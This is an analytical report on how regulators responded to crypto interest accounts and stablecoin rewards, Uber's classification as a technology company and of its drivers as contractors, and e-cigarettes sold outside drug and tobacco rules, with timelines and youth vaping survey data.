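| Gemini Earn | 100 percent | in coins |

How a claim is valued matters as much as the percentage repaid. Bitcoin traded at about $16,000 when BlockFi failed and around $60,000 when its administrators announced full repayment in mid-2024. Because claims were valued at the earlier price, a customer who had deposited one bitcoin got back about a quarter of its mid-2024 value. Gemini Earn customers got back their coins, which had more than doubled in value. At Celsius, the bankruptcy judge ruled that coins in interest accounts belonged to the company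 under its terms of use, so the customers who had deposited them were treated as unsecured creditors. Celsius's founder, Alex Mashinsky, later pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 12 years in prison.

### The SEC backs down

The SEC changed direction after a new administration took office in January 2025. That February it dropped a wider case that accused Coinbase of running an unregistered exchange and selling an unregistered investment program. In January 2026 it dropped what remained of the Gemini Earn case, noting that customers had recovered all their coins.

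The SEC reversed its policy more easily than the CFTC did on prediction markets, where the CFTC had to replace an existing rule. The SEC had dealt with crypto lending one company at a time and had never written a rule about it, so its new leaders could change the policy just by ending lawsuits. They did not cancel BlockFi's settlement or overturn the judge's 2024 decision. State securities laws still apply, and a state regulator could bring another case like New Jersey's.

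### From interest to rewards

By then the industry was promoting stablecoins as a different way to earn a yield. A stablecoin issuer takes in a dollar for each coin and invests it, mostly in safe assets such as short-term government debt. Banks worried that issuers would share the interest on these reserves with customers and draw deposits away from banks.

Congress addressed this in the GENIUS Act, a stablecoin law signed on July 18, 2025. It requires issuers to hold at least a dollar of approved reserves for every dollar of coins, and bars them from paying holders interest "solely in connection with the holding, use, or retention" of a coin. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) notes that the act does not stop exchanges from paying interest to their customers. Under the act, payment stablecoins are also not securities, which makes *Howey* and *Reves* less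 useful against them.

Most people hold stablecoins through an exchange, so the gap is large. The issuer pays the exchange, and the exchange pays the customer a "reward". *The OCC Left One Door Open on Stablecoin Yield* (Gayed, 2026) reports that Coinbase receives all the reserve income on USDC held on its platform and half of the rest. This cost Circle, USDC's issuer, $324.6 million in the second quarter of 2026. ABC News' *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards* (2026) reported that Coinbase was paying up to 3.5 percent on USDC, while the average savings account paid 0.38 percent. On $10,000, that is up to $350 a year instead of $38.

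Five years earlier, the SEC had stopped Coinbase from paying 4 percent on the same coin through a product called Lend. Lend was riskier because it would have passed customers' coins to borrowers who might default, whereas rewards come from interest on reserves that the law restricts to safe assets. Customers who earn rewards still lack deposit insurance, and consumer groups worry that these customers will mistake rewards for bank interest.

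Banks object mainly to the competition for deposits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Stablecoin Yield Debate* (2026) cites a Treasury advisory council's finding that $6.6 trillion in bank deposits was "at risk" from stablecoins. Banks use deposits to make loans, so they argue that rewards would reduce lending. But if issuers keep their reserves in banks, the money would return to the banking system as the issuers' deposits. Estimates of the effect therefore vary widely. According to Gayed, White House economists calculated that banning yield would raise bank lending by only $2.1 billion, or 0.02 percent, while community banks warned of losing at least $850 billion in lending if rewards continued. Both the administration and the banks had a position to defend, and neither estimate is conclusive.

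The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, first sided with the banks. In February 2026 it proposed to presume that an issuer was breaking the law if it had an arrangement with a related company that paid holders a yield. The law firm Manatt's *OCC Issues First Substantive Rulemaking Under the Genius Act* identified the deal between Circle and Coinbase as one of the proposal's two targets. After crypto companies objected, the OCC dropped the presumption from its final rule of October 21, which takes effect on January 18, 2027.

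Reports conflict on what the rule allows. ABC News reported that exchanges could keep passing earnings on to customers, but Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) reported that they could not pay rewards simply for holding stablecoins. Gayed's more careful reading is that the OCC neither legalized the rewards nor assumed them illegal, and will judge each arrangement separately. The American Bankers Association complained that the rule would "preserve the status quo", so the banks, at least, expected the payments to continue.

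### Congress runs out of time

A broader crypto bill, the CLARITY Act, could have closed the gap. According to *Prohibiting Interest and Yield on Stablecoin Balances, Sec. 404*, a summary from Senator Lummis' office, the bill would bar exchanges from paying rewards merely for holding stablecoins but allow rewards for using them in payments. Congress would write a functional test into the statute and give regulators a year to define which rewards are not "economically or functionally equivalent" to bank interest.

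The two industries could not agree on earlier wording, and Coinbase withdrew its support in January 2026 partly because of a stricter version. In a September 15 Senate vote on whether to take up the bill, supporters fell about ten votes short of the 60 they needed, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto's DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). The bill expires on January 3, 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026), Daodu considered a rewritten bill in the next Congress more likely than passage in this one.

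### The four dates

For crypto interest accounts, the dates are:

1. **Launch:** March 2019, when BlockFi announced its account. Celsius had started the year before, so the date could be 2018.
2. **First official action:** July 2021, when New Jersey ordered BlockFi to stop. State regulators had contacted the company privately that January.
3. **First binding ruling:** February 2022, when the SEC and state regulators settled with BlockFi. The settlement bound only BlockFi, but it classified the product as a security.
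4. **Settled regime in most of the market:** not yet reached.

The first two lags are a little over two years and just under three. The original accounts were in effect banned, since BlockFi failed before it could sell a registered version. Regulators have so far tolerated stablecoin rewards. Reassertion has therefore been partly undone. The SEC has given up its remaining court case over interest accounts, and Coinbase customers can again earn a yield that federal officials once blocked, though from a safer source.

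## Ride-hailing: taxi service offered as a software platform

Uber told transport regulators that it was a technology company, not a carrier, so the licensing and safety rules for taxis and limousines did not apply to it. It also said that its drivers were independent contractors, not employees, so labor laws such as the minimum wage did not cover them. Officials challenged the technology label within months, but California then wrote new rules that suited the company. The contractor label has lasted longer, and judges, legislators and voters still disagree about it.

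### Ordered to stop after five months

Uber began as UberCab, with a trial launch in San Francisco in May 2010, according to the blog *San Francisco Legal Market Marketing* (2017). Customers could summon only black luxury cars, which cost about one and a half times as much as a taxi.

That October, the city's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines, sent UberCab cease-and-desist letters. VentureBeat reported that the agencies objected that UberCab had no carrier permit and charged by the mile instead of at a flat or hourly rate. Its chief executive, Ryan Graves, replied that the drivers already had state livery licenses and that the company was only "facilitating a connection" between them and passengers.

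Uber responded to the orders to stop by changing its name and continuing to operate, whereas fantasy sports companies left Nevada when the state required them to get a license. Techdirt's *Company Making Cab/Limo Rides More Efficient Ordered To Stop* called the orders an attempt to limit competition and noted that they had brought Uber more attention. Uber had raised only $1.25 million and served one city, so officials could probably have closed it with little political backlash. But Graves said the agencies had told him they didn't want to shut it down. The dispute may also have seemed minor because Uber used licensed drivers.

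The issue became harder to treat as minor when Lyft, SideCar and Uber's cheaper service, UberX, began connecting passengers with people driving their own cars. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission sent the three companies cease-and-desist letters and fined them $20,000 each. In December 2012 the commission began writing rules for the industry, and in 2013 its staff reached settlements that let all three operate while that work continued.

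### A new category in California

CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejects Uber's claim to be a technology company. Uber had compared itself to Google, which did not become an electric utility by offering PowerMeter, a program that showed households how much power they used. The commission replied that Google took no money from those households, whereas Uber collected the fare and kept a share. It concluded that Uber performed "essentially the same function as a limousine or shuttle company dispatch office".

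Lyft and SideCar argued that their passengers' payments were voluntary, much as sweepstakes casinos argue that their customers do not pay to gamble. The commission cited its own 1965 decision about a skating arena owner who wanted to drive customers to his rink. In that case, the commission held that even a free ride counted as transport "for compensation" if the business gained from it.

The companies were therefore carriers, but the commission still had to decide which kind. In California, cities regulate taxis, while the state regulates charter-party carriers, a category that includes limousines and covers only prearranged rides. The commission set no minimum notice for a ride to count as prearranged, whereas Washington State required at least 15 minutes. It reasoned that passengers arrange a ride in advance when they download the app, accept its terms and enter their location, even if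 the car arrives two minutes later.

The commission applied a functional test when it looked past the software and found a transport business, but then used a rather formal one, how customers ordered the ride, to distinguish the service from a taxi. The second decision greatly benefited the companies because it kept them out of the cities' taxi rules.

On September 19, 2013, the California Public Utilities Commission created the "transportation network company", a type of charter-party carrier that uses an app to connect passengers with drivers in their own cars. Each company needed a state permit and insurance of at least $1 million per incident. It also had to check drivers' criminal records, train the drivers and have their cars pass a 19-point inspection. Drivers could not accept passengers who hailed them on the street.

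Uber lost the argument over its label, but the new rules were ones it could easily accept. They did not limit the number of cars or set fares, although Pollman and Barry describe both restrictions as common in taxi regulation. Uber had already welcomed the proposed version in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013), saying that UberX had provided the required safety and insurance protections from the start.

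The commission had found a real problem with insurance, however. If a limousine crashed on a trip booked through Uber, the limousine's insurer might refuse to pay because the driver had calculated the fare by Uber's method instead of the one his permit required. The commission expected Uber to refuse too, arguing that it was only an app, which could have left an injured passenger with nobody to pay the claim. Uber's original black-car service fell outside the new category because its drivers used commercial vehicles, so the commission separately gave Uber 30 days to prove that it had $1 million in coverage for those trips.

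Uber did not fully comply even with the new rules. In January 2016, CPUC's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt* (2016) found that an Uber subsidiary had violated the 2013 decision. KTVU's *San Francisco residents react as Uber faces $7.3M fine* reported that Uber had failed to properly file three required sets of information. According to the report, Uber would lose its license within about a month unless it paid the $7.3 million fine and supplied the information.

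### State rules over city rules

Los Angeles tried to enforce its own rules in June 2013, when its taxicab administrator sent Uber, Lyft and SideCar cease-and-desist letters even though the state had authorized the companies to operate, according to Auto Rental News' *Los Angeles Car-Sharing Companies Receive Cease-and-Desist Order* (2013). Los Angeles and other cities kept fighting the companies' arrival after the CPUC adopted its rules, but their legal argument was weak because the commission had classified the service as something other than a taxi.

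Most other US states later passed laws using California's category, and many of those laws barred cities from adding their own requirements. Texas passed such a law after Uber and Lyft left Austin over the city's fingerprint checks for drivers, and both companies then returned. Uber used state preemption against cities much as Kalshi uses federal preemption against states. Negotiating with one legislature is much less work for a company than negotiating with hundreds of city councils. Passengers also benefit from consistent rules when a trip crosses a city boundary. But cities still have to manage the traffic, and these laws took away much of their power to do so.

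Uber operated in London under an ordinary license for private hire cars, so Britain did not need a new category. This kind of license gives officials some leverage. London's transport authority has refused to renew Uber's license on safety grounds, but Uber kept operating while it appealed and won the license back.

Uber hoped that EU rules on online services and on cross-border trade in services would limit national licensing requirements. In December 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Barcelona taxi drivers' case that they did not. The court's *The service provided by Uber connecting individuals with non-professional drivers* (2017) adds that the EU had adopted no common rules for urban transport of this kind, so national governments could set their own.

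### How Uber mobilized its riders

Uber's supporters were active from the start. After the 2010 orders, one of them, @mikerowan, posted a petition titled *Let UberCab be Uber*, urging readers to "push the law and lawmakers" to praise innovation. By 2015 Uber could run much larger campaigns itself, because it could reach every customer through its app.

New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on Uber's growth that year. Pollman and Barry describe the company's response:

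1. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which claimed to show what service would be like under the mayor's plan.
2. Customers who pressed it consistently saw a predicted wait of 25 minutes.
3. The app then directed them to a petition against the plan.
4. Uber also contacted riders and drivers directly, and city hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days.
5. It offered free rides to people willing to attend a protest at city hall.

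The city dropped the cap, at least temporarily. In a city of more than eight million people, 20,000 emails is not many, so the campaign's speed and publicity probably mattered more than its size. Uber also controlled the evidence riders saw. The 25-minute wait was its own prediction about a policy it opposed, and riders saw it when they wanted a car.

This method is limited by riders' own interests. Riders want cheap and plentiful cars, so they are likely to oppose a cap, but they have less reason to support higher pay for drivers, which could raise fares. Uber could therefore expect its customers to help it defend both labels, while its drivers had an interest in resisting one of them.

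### Drivers as workers in Britain

Two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, brought a test case against Uber, arguing that they were "workers". This British legal category includes employees and some self-employed people, and carries rights to the minimum wage and paid leave. Uber replied that it was a technology provider and booking agent. Under its written contracts, each driver sold the ride directly to the passenger and paid Uber a service fee, which was 20 percent of the fare in these cases.

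The drivers won at an employment tribunal in 2016, when Uber had around 40,000 drivers in the UK. Uber appealed three times and lost each time. *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court's summary of the final ruling, reports that the judges unanimously rejected the idea that the written contracts should be the starting point. Parliament passed the employment laws at issue to protect people with little say over their pay and conditions, and an employer could easily defeat that purpose if it could decide who qualified through its own contracts.

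The judges looked instead at how Uber ran the service. Uber set the maximum fare and imposed the contract terms. It logged drivers out for ten minutes if they declined too many trips. It warned drivers with low ratings and could eventually remove their access to the app. It also limited communication between drivers and passengers, which made it hard for drivers to build up regular customers. In practice, drivers could earn more only by working longer hours.

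The court also upheld a broad definition of working time, which covers any period when a driver is logged in, inside the area where he is licensed, and ready to accept trips. A driver who meets these conditions for ten hours but carries passengers for only six can count all ten toward the minimum wage. Uber's best counterargument was that drivers chose when and how much to work. The judges agreed that they did, but thought this freedom did not outweigh Uber's control over drivers once they had logged in.

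### Drivers as contractors in California

California's legislators took a similar view in 2019 when they passed Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), which wrote into statute the "ABC test" that the state's highest court had adopted a year earlier. Under this test, a worker is an employee unless the company proves that (A) the worker is free from its control, (B) the work falls outside its usual business, and (C) the worker runs an independent business doing that kind of work.

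Under Part B, whether Uber can classify its drivers as contractors depends partly on what Uber sells. Driving passengers is arguably outside its usual business if it sells software, but clearly part of that business if it sells rides. The CPUC had already decided that Uber was in the transport business, so the company would have had difficulty passing the test.

The companies asked voters to change the law instead. Proposition 22, on the November 2020 ballot, classified app-based drivers as independent contractors if the companies met several conditions, and gave the drivers limited benefits. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash each contributed $30 million in October 2019, the month after the governor signed AB5 (California Secretary of State, 2020). Total spending reached about $224 million, the most for any ballot measure in the state's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been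 spent on California’s ballot measure battles*. Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies supplied more than $200 million of it.

Voters approved Proposition 22 by 58.6 to 41.4 percent. We cannot tell how they would have voted after a more evenly funded campaign. Many Californians used these services and may have sincerely preferred the companies' version. The measure also made its terms hard to undo. KQED's *Prop. 22 Explained* described the new category of worker as nearly impossible to change.

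Several drivers and a union then challenged the measure in court. California's constitution gives the legislature "plenary power" over workers' compensation, the insurance system for injuries on the job, and Proposition 22 left drivers outside that system. The state's supreme court unanimously upheld the contractor clause on July 25, 2024. According to Justia's *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), the court held that the legislature's power was not exclusive, so voters could also pass laws on the subject. The court did not decide whether other parts of the measure improperly restrict the legislature, because nobody had raised that question.

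### The European directive and its deadline

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024 after nearly three years of negotiations. No government voted against it, though Germany abstained (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

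MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) explains that each country decides which facts count as signs of control under the presumption. A government could therefore meet the deadline with a law that few drivers can use. The directive's rules on software are more specific. For example, a platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

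Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only four of the 27 did so on time, namely Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Unions warned that some other countries planned to weaken their existing labor laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*).

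Governments risk fairly little by adopting EU rules on gig work late. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, note that the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in adopting a different directive, on whistleblowers, but that is a small sum for a national government. They also cite a European Commission estimate that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as independent contractors.

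Companies can already face larger penalties under other laws. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. Such cases address particular abuses but do not change most drivers' employment status.

### Outdated rules or a successful violation

Supporters argue that Uber forced governments to repair bad rules. Mercatus Center's *A Disruptive Innovation Like Uber Is Not 'Spontaneous Deregulation'* points out that a New York taxi medallion, the permit needed to operate a cab, once cost more than $1 million. Limits on the number of cabs protected the people who already owned medallions. It also argues that passenger ratings gave drivers a stronger incentive to provide good service than complaints to a taxi company did. On this account, officials should have fixed the rules long before Uber forced them to.

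Critics respond that Uber broke the law until the law changed. Pollman and Barry observe that some companies plan to change a law and violate it in the meantime. Taxi owners who had bought medallions under the old rules lost money as medallion prices fell, while Uber, which ignored those rules, became worth billions. A rival that waited for permission would have entered the market years after Uber.

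The favorable account is more persuasive about limits on the number of cars than about safety. The CPUC kept or adapted many traditional safety requirements, and it would have had little reason to do so if those requirements served only taxi companies. It also found that Uber's arrangements might have left injured people without insurance. Passengers gained from Uber's early arrival, but they and other road users also faced a risk that few of them could have known about.

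Both accounts fit the contractor label less well. The minimum wage was not an obscure rule protecting taxi companies, and legislators had recently passed AB5 with businesses like Uber in mind. Proposition 22 was also a lawful way to change AB5. The objection to it is that the companies could outspend everyone else, which is a complaint about how California makes laws as much as about Uber.

### The four dates for each label

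The two labels have separate histories:

| | Technology company, not carrier | Contractor, not employee |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2010 | May 2010 |
| First official action | October 2010, cease-and-desist letters | 2015 at the latest, when a federal court in California presumed that drivers were employees |
| First binding rule or ruling | September 2013, California's new category | 2016, British tribunal ruling |
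| Settled regime in most of the market | December 2017, EU court ruling | Not yet reached |

For the technology label, the lags are about five months, three years and seven and a half years. The outcome is a license, usually under rules written for the new category. The date used for the last lag is a matter of judgment, because most US states had adopted their own versions of California's category by then, but the EU ruling left each member state to choose its own rules.

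For the contractor label, the first two lags are about five and six years. A California labor official had ruled in Uber's favor before the federal court considered the question, so the first official action came somewhat earlier than 2015. The British ruling initially covered only the drivers who had sued, and Uber's appeals lasted until February 2021. The case is still censored because the outcome differs so much by place. Britain has brought drivers back under much of its labor law, California has given the companies their own category, and 23 EU countries have missed the deadline to adopt the directive in full.

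## E-cigarettes: nicotine offered outside drug and tobacco rules

An electronic cigarette is a battery-powered device that heats a liquid containing nicotine, so the user inhales vapor instead of smoke. A medicine needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. American e-cigarette companies argued that they were selling tobacco products rather than medicines, a label that then carried almost no obligations for them. Federal courts agreed in 2010, and the companies sold e-cigarettes for more than five years after that without a federal minimum age for buyers.

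### Drug, tobacco product or consumer good

Under federal law, a drug includes any article intended to treat disease or "to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine affects the body, and companies sell nicotine gum and patches as drugs. If e-cigarettes were regulated as drugs, a company would have had to prove, usually with clinical trials, that its device was safe and effective before selling it.

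Before 2009, tobacco products were largely unregulated apart from warning labels and limited advertising restrictions, according to the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network (2016). The Tobacco Control Act of that year gave the FDA power over how companies make, market and sell them. The maker of a new tobacco product must now show that selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the smokers who would switch to the product against the people, especially teenagers, who would start using nicotine because of it. At first, the act covered only cigarettes, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and the FDA had to write a rule before it could regulate anything else made from tobacco.

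Until the FDA wrote its rule, federal law in effect treated e-cigarettes like ordinary consumer goods, such as flashlights. These goods need no approval, and authorities can usually act against defects and false advertising only once a product is on sale.

### The Sottera ruling

The FDA first tried to regulate e-cigarettes under drug law. It began detaining imported e-cigarettes in 2008, and on April 15, 2009 it refused entry to a shipment from NJOY, which had imported them since 2007. The agency had taken a similar position in 1987 on the Favor Smokeless Cigarette, a small tube that delivered nicotine vapor, but no court had reviewed that position. Another importer, Smoking Everywhere, sued, and NJOY joined the case.

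The importers won in January 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision that December. Judge Williams (2010), in *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, relied on a Supreme Court decision from 2000 about ordinary cigarettes. The FDA can approve a drug only if it is safe and effective, and the agency had called tobacco unsafe, so classifying cigarettes as drugs would have forced it to ban them. The Supreme Court concluded that Congress could not have wanted a ban, because it had passed six laws on tobacco without imposing one. Williams read the decision as covering every tobacco product sold without therapeutic claims. NJOY's nicotine came from tobacco plants and the company marketed its product for "smoking pleasure", so the FDA could regulate the product only as tobacco.

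This test was formal, because the category depended on how the company described the product and not on what nicotine does to the body. It also discouraged health claims, since a company needed drug approval if it advertised e-cigarettes as a way to quit smoking but not if it advertised them as a pleasure. Smoking Everywhere had advertised pleasure, and the trial judge found that the main theme of its marketing was that e-cigarettes were "fun and exciting", as quoted in Tobacco Control Laws' *Smoking Everywhere v. Food and Drug Administration*.

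Williams thought the public would still be protected because the FDA could use its new tobacco powers to limit any harm. The FDA did have those powers, but it took until 2016 to apply them to e-cigarettes.

### A rule with a moving deadline

The FDA's *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject* (2016), proposed in April 2014, extended the agency's authority to e-cigarettes, cigars and other tobacco products from August 8, 2016. The rule banned sales to anyone under 18, according to Convenience Store News' *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Deeming Regulation*.

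The industry had grown while the FDA deliberated. American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* notes that the number of affected firms rose from 25 in the proposal to 200 in the final rule. The FDA's estimate of the hours companies would spend on applications for new products rose from about 135,000 to more than 1.2 million.

Products already on sale by February 15, 2007 did not need authorization, and a later product could go through a shorter application process if it closely resembled one of them. Few e-cigarettes could qualify, because the first reached the US market only in early 2007. The law firm Venable (2016) warned that the cost of full applications could "eliminate a large portion of the vapor industry".

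Companies could keep selling existing products while they prepared their applications, which were first due in August 2018. In 2017 a new FDA commissioner postponed the deadline to August 2022. Pediatricians and health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the agency could not suspend the law in this way. He set a deadline of May 2020, which the pandemic delayed to September 9, 2020. Companies therefore had four years under the rule before they had to apply.

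### Juul and the youth surveys

The National Youth Tobacco Survey is given to students in grades 6 to 12 at a sample of schools, usually once a year. In its results, a current user is a student who used an e-cigarette on at least one of the previous 30 days.

| Year | High school users | Middle school users |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2012 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| 2013 | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| 2014 | 13.4% | 3.9% |
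| 2015 | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| 2016 | 11.3% | 4.3% |
| 2017 | 11.7% | 3.3% |
| 2018 | 20.8% | 4.9% |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 10.5% |
| 2020 | 19.6% | 4.7% |
| 2021 | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 14.1% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 7.1% | 2.6% |

The 2021 figures are not strictly comparable, because many students answered from home during the pandemic.

Juul, a slim device that looks like a USB drive, went on sale in 2015. Its liquid used nicotine salts, which let people inhale a strong dose without much throat irritation. By late 2018 it had roughly three-quarters of US retail e-cigarette sales. The FDA's commissioner, who had postponed the application deadline a year earlier, was by then calling teenage vaping an epidemic. Juul dropped its mango, mint and creme flavors in 2019 and has since paid about $3 billion to settle lawsuits over teenage use, according to CBS News'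 *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026). Juul doesn't account for all of the rise in teenage vaping, since high school use had tripled in 2014, before the device existed.

*E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) estimates that 1.44 million students, or 5.2 percent, were current e-cigarette users in early 2025, and that more than a quarter of them vaped daily. The survey included 23,630 students, but only 36 percent of the selected schools took part, and about 83 percent of the students in those schools responded. The overall response rate was therefore roughly 30 percent, and the estimate could be wrong if vaping was more or less common at the schools that declined.

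High school use has nevertheless fallen by about three-quarters since 2019, too much for sampling error to explain. The FDA's rule probably caused only part of the decline. The largest drops came in 2020 and 2021, when schools closed, Juul had withdrawn its most popular flavors, and the agency had not yet authorized any e-cigarettes.

### The 2019 lung injuries

In August 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began investigating severe lung injuries among people who vaped. By February 2020 it had counted 2,807 hospitalizations or deaths, including 68 confirmed deaths. Of the patients who reported what they had vaped, about 82 percent had used products containing THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, and 14 percent reported using only nicotine. Laboratory tests found vitamin E acetate, an additive in illicit THC cartridges, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients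 but from none of 99 healthy people.

Officials still acted mainly against nicotine products. In September 2019 the White House announced a plan to remove most flavored e-cigarettes from the market, Michigan and New York ordered emergency bans on flavors, and Massachusetts halted all sales of vaping products. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products to 21 that December. In January 2020 the FDA said it would act against cartridges in flavors other than tobacco and menthol.

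The cause of the injuries was still uncertain when officials announced the first of these measures, and the public used the word "vaping" for both nicotine and THC products. Illicit THC cartridges were already illegal, so a new ban would have changed little, but companies were selling flavored nicotine openly. The alarming youth figures for 2019 also came out that September. Harm to minors, which has since prompted laws on AI companion chatbots as well, was already a reason to restrict nicotine, and the outbreak made restrictions politically urgent. The outbreak did not cause everything that followed, since the Maryland judge had set the 2020 deadline in July, before the CDC began its investigation.

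The FDA's January policy exempted disposable e-cigarettes. Among high school users, the share using disposables rose from 2.4 percent in 2019 to 26.5 percent in 2020.

### Synthetic nicotine

Puff Bar, a leading disposable e-cigarette brand, stopped US sales in July 2020 after an FDA warning. It returned in early 2021 with nicotine made in a laboratory. The Tobacco Control Act covered products "made or derived from tobacco", so the company said the act no longer applied to its products. In a survey that year, Puff Bar was the most popular brand among high school users.

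This label carried a risk that the original one had not. *Sottera* protected e-cigarettes from drug law because they were tobacco products, so a product whose nicotine didn't come from tobacco might have been subject to drug law. The FDA never tested this argument in court, and it no longer needed to after March 2022, when Congress amended the definition of a tobacco product to cover nicotine from any source. The change took effect on April 14. Companies had until May 14 to apply for authorization, and from July 13 they could not lawfully sell products without it.

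Congress closed the gap about 14 months after Puff Bar's return, while e-cigarettes made with tobacco nicotine had gone nine and a half years without federal tobacco rules. This comparison makes Congress look somewhat faster than it was, because smaller companies had sold synthetic nicotine for several years before Puff Bar. The task was also much smaller the second time, since the FDA already had a tobacco center and an application process, and Congress only needed to change a definition.

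Enforcement was slower. Companies filed about a million applications, and many products stayed on sale after the July deadline. Lawsuits over synthetic nicotine also continue. Law360's *FDA Rule For Nicotine Pouches Likely Flawed, Judge Says* reported in June 2026 that a Florida federal court had barred the FDA from stopping sales of one brand of synthetic nicotine pouches, which users place in the mouth. The court thought the agency had probably acted illegally by not analyzing what its testing requirements would cost small businesses. Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA’s Vape Rule* reports that an appeals court rejected a similar challenge.

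### Refused but still on sale

By the September 2020 deadline, companies had applied to sell more than 6.5 million products. The FDA authorized its first e-cigarette, a tobacco-flavored Vuse, in October 2021 and refused most flavored products. It wanted evidence that flavored products helped adult smokers switch more than tobacco-flavored ones did, a standard called comparative efficacy.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, thought this unfair. Its judges complained that the FDA's "dizzying" instructions had never mentioned an across-the-board ban on flavors, a complaint the court repeated in a later case (Fifth Circuit, 2024). In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* that the agency had not unfairly changed its standards. On August 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit set aside refusals in seven consolidated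 cases on a different ground (Keller and Heckman's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026)). It held that the FDA should have invited public comment before adopting the comparative efficacy standard (Mealey's *5th Circuit Says FDA's Vape Application Rule Violated APA* (2026)).

Outside the courtroom, a refusal often made little difference. Using survey data, Seaman Jones and colleagues found that Geek Bar was the most common brand among students who vaped, used by 64 percent, followed by Elf Bar, Lost Mary and Raz. Companies in Shenzhen, China, make all four, and none had FDA authorization at the time. Vuse, which had some authorized products, came fifth at 16 percent. Nearly nine in ten of these students used flavors other than tobacco. In September 2025, US officials announced that they had seized 4.7 million illegal e-cigarettes in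 Chicago, worth $86.5 million, but sellers can replace lost shipments and change brand names. Elf Bar, for example, also goes by EBDesign and EBCreate, and the survey counts all three names together.

Weak enforcement hurts companies that comply. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but many companies wait years. In September 2026, two subsidiaries of the cigarette company Altria sued the agency, citing a backlog of millions of applications (Altria, 2026). R.J. Reynolds subsidiaries asked to join, arguing that the delays hold back their products while illegal Chinese ones flood the market (Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*). Big tobacco companies can better afford the application process than small rivals can, so their frustration suggests that authorization is currently worth less than it costs.

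### Looser federal policy in 2026

On May 5, 2026, the FDA authorized e-cigarettes in flavors other than tobacco or menthol for the first time. The products are mango and blueberry pods that the company Glas sells under the names Gold and Sapphire. Customers must verify their age with government identification and pair the device with their phone, and the device stops working when it is away from the phone. The FDA (2026) said that effective age controls gave companies an additional way to meet the public health standard.

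In a memo released in June, the FDA conceded that adults using Glas's fruit flavors had not done significantly better than those using a tobacco flavor. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the agency excused Glas from showing an added benefit because young people were unlikely to use a locked device. That is reasonable if the lock works outside the company's tests. The FDA cited the decision to the Fifth Circuit as proof that it judged each product individually, but the court ruled against the agency (FDA Law Blog, 2026).

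Later in May the FDA published a policy that lets companies launch certain e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches before it has fully reviewed them. Some of the officials responsible for enforcement learned of it only the night before, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). The agency took no public comments, although industry lobbyists had spent months complaining to the White House about its commissioner, who resigned that month. Pediatricians, health groups and parents sued in July, arguing that the policy ignores the review the statute requires (Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). The maker of a flavored liquid called Naked 100 has asked to defend the policy, saying its products could otherwise disappear from stores.

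In August, the FDA authorized an updated Juul with optional age verification. On September 28, the FDA (2026) said it intended to consider replacing its 2021 rule on applications. It gave the spread of the illicit market as one reason.

### Harm reduction and the British approach

Supporters of looser rules argue that smokers have the most to lose from a ban. More than 25 million Americans still smoke cigarettes, which are far more dangerous than e-cigarettes because of the smoke. *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules for approving nicotine* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that cigarettes do not have to go through the approval process that obstructs their safer substitutes. Some tobacco-control veterans, including Cliff Douglas, also want regulation to reflect a "continuum of risk" (Douglas's speech is reported in 2Firsts' *Cliff Douglas*, 2026).

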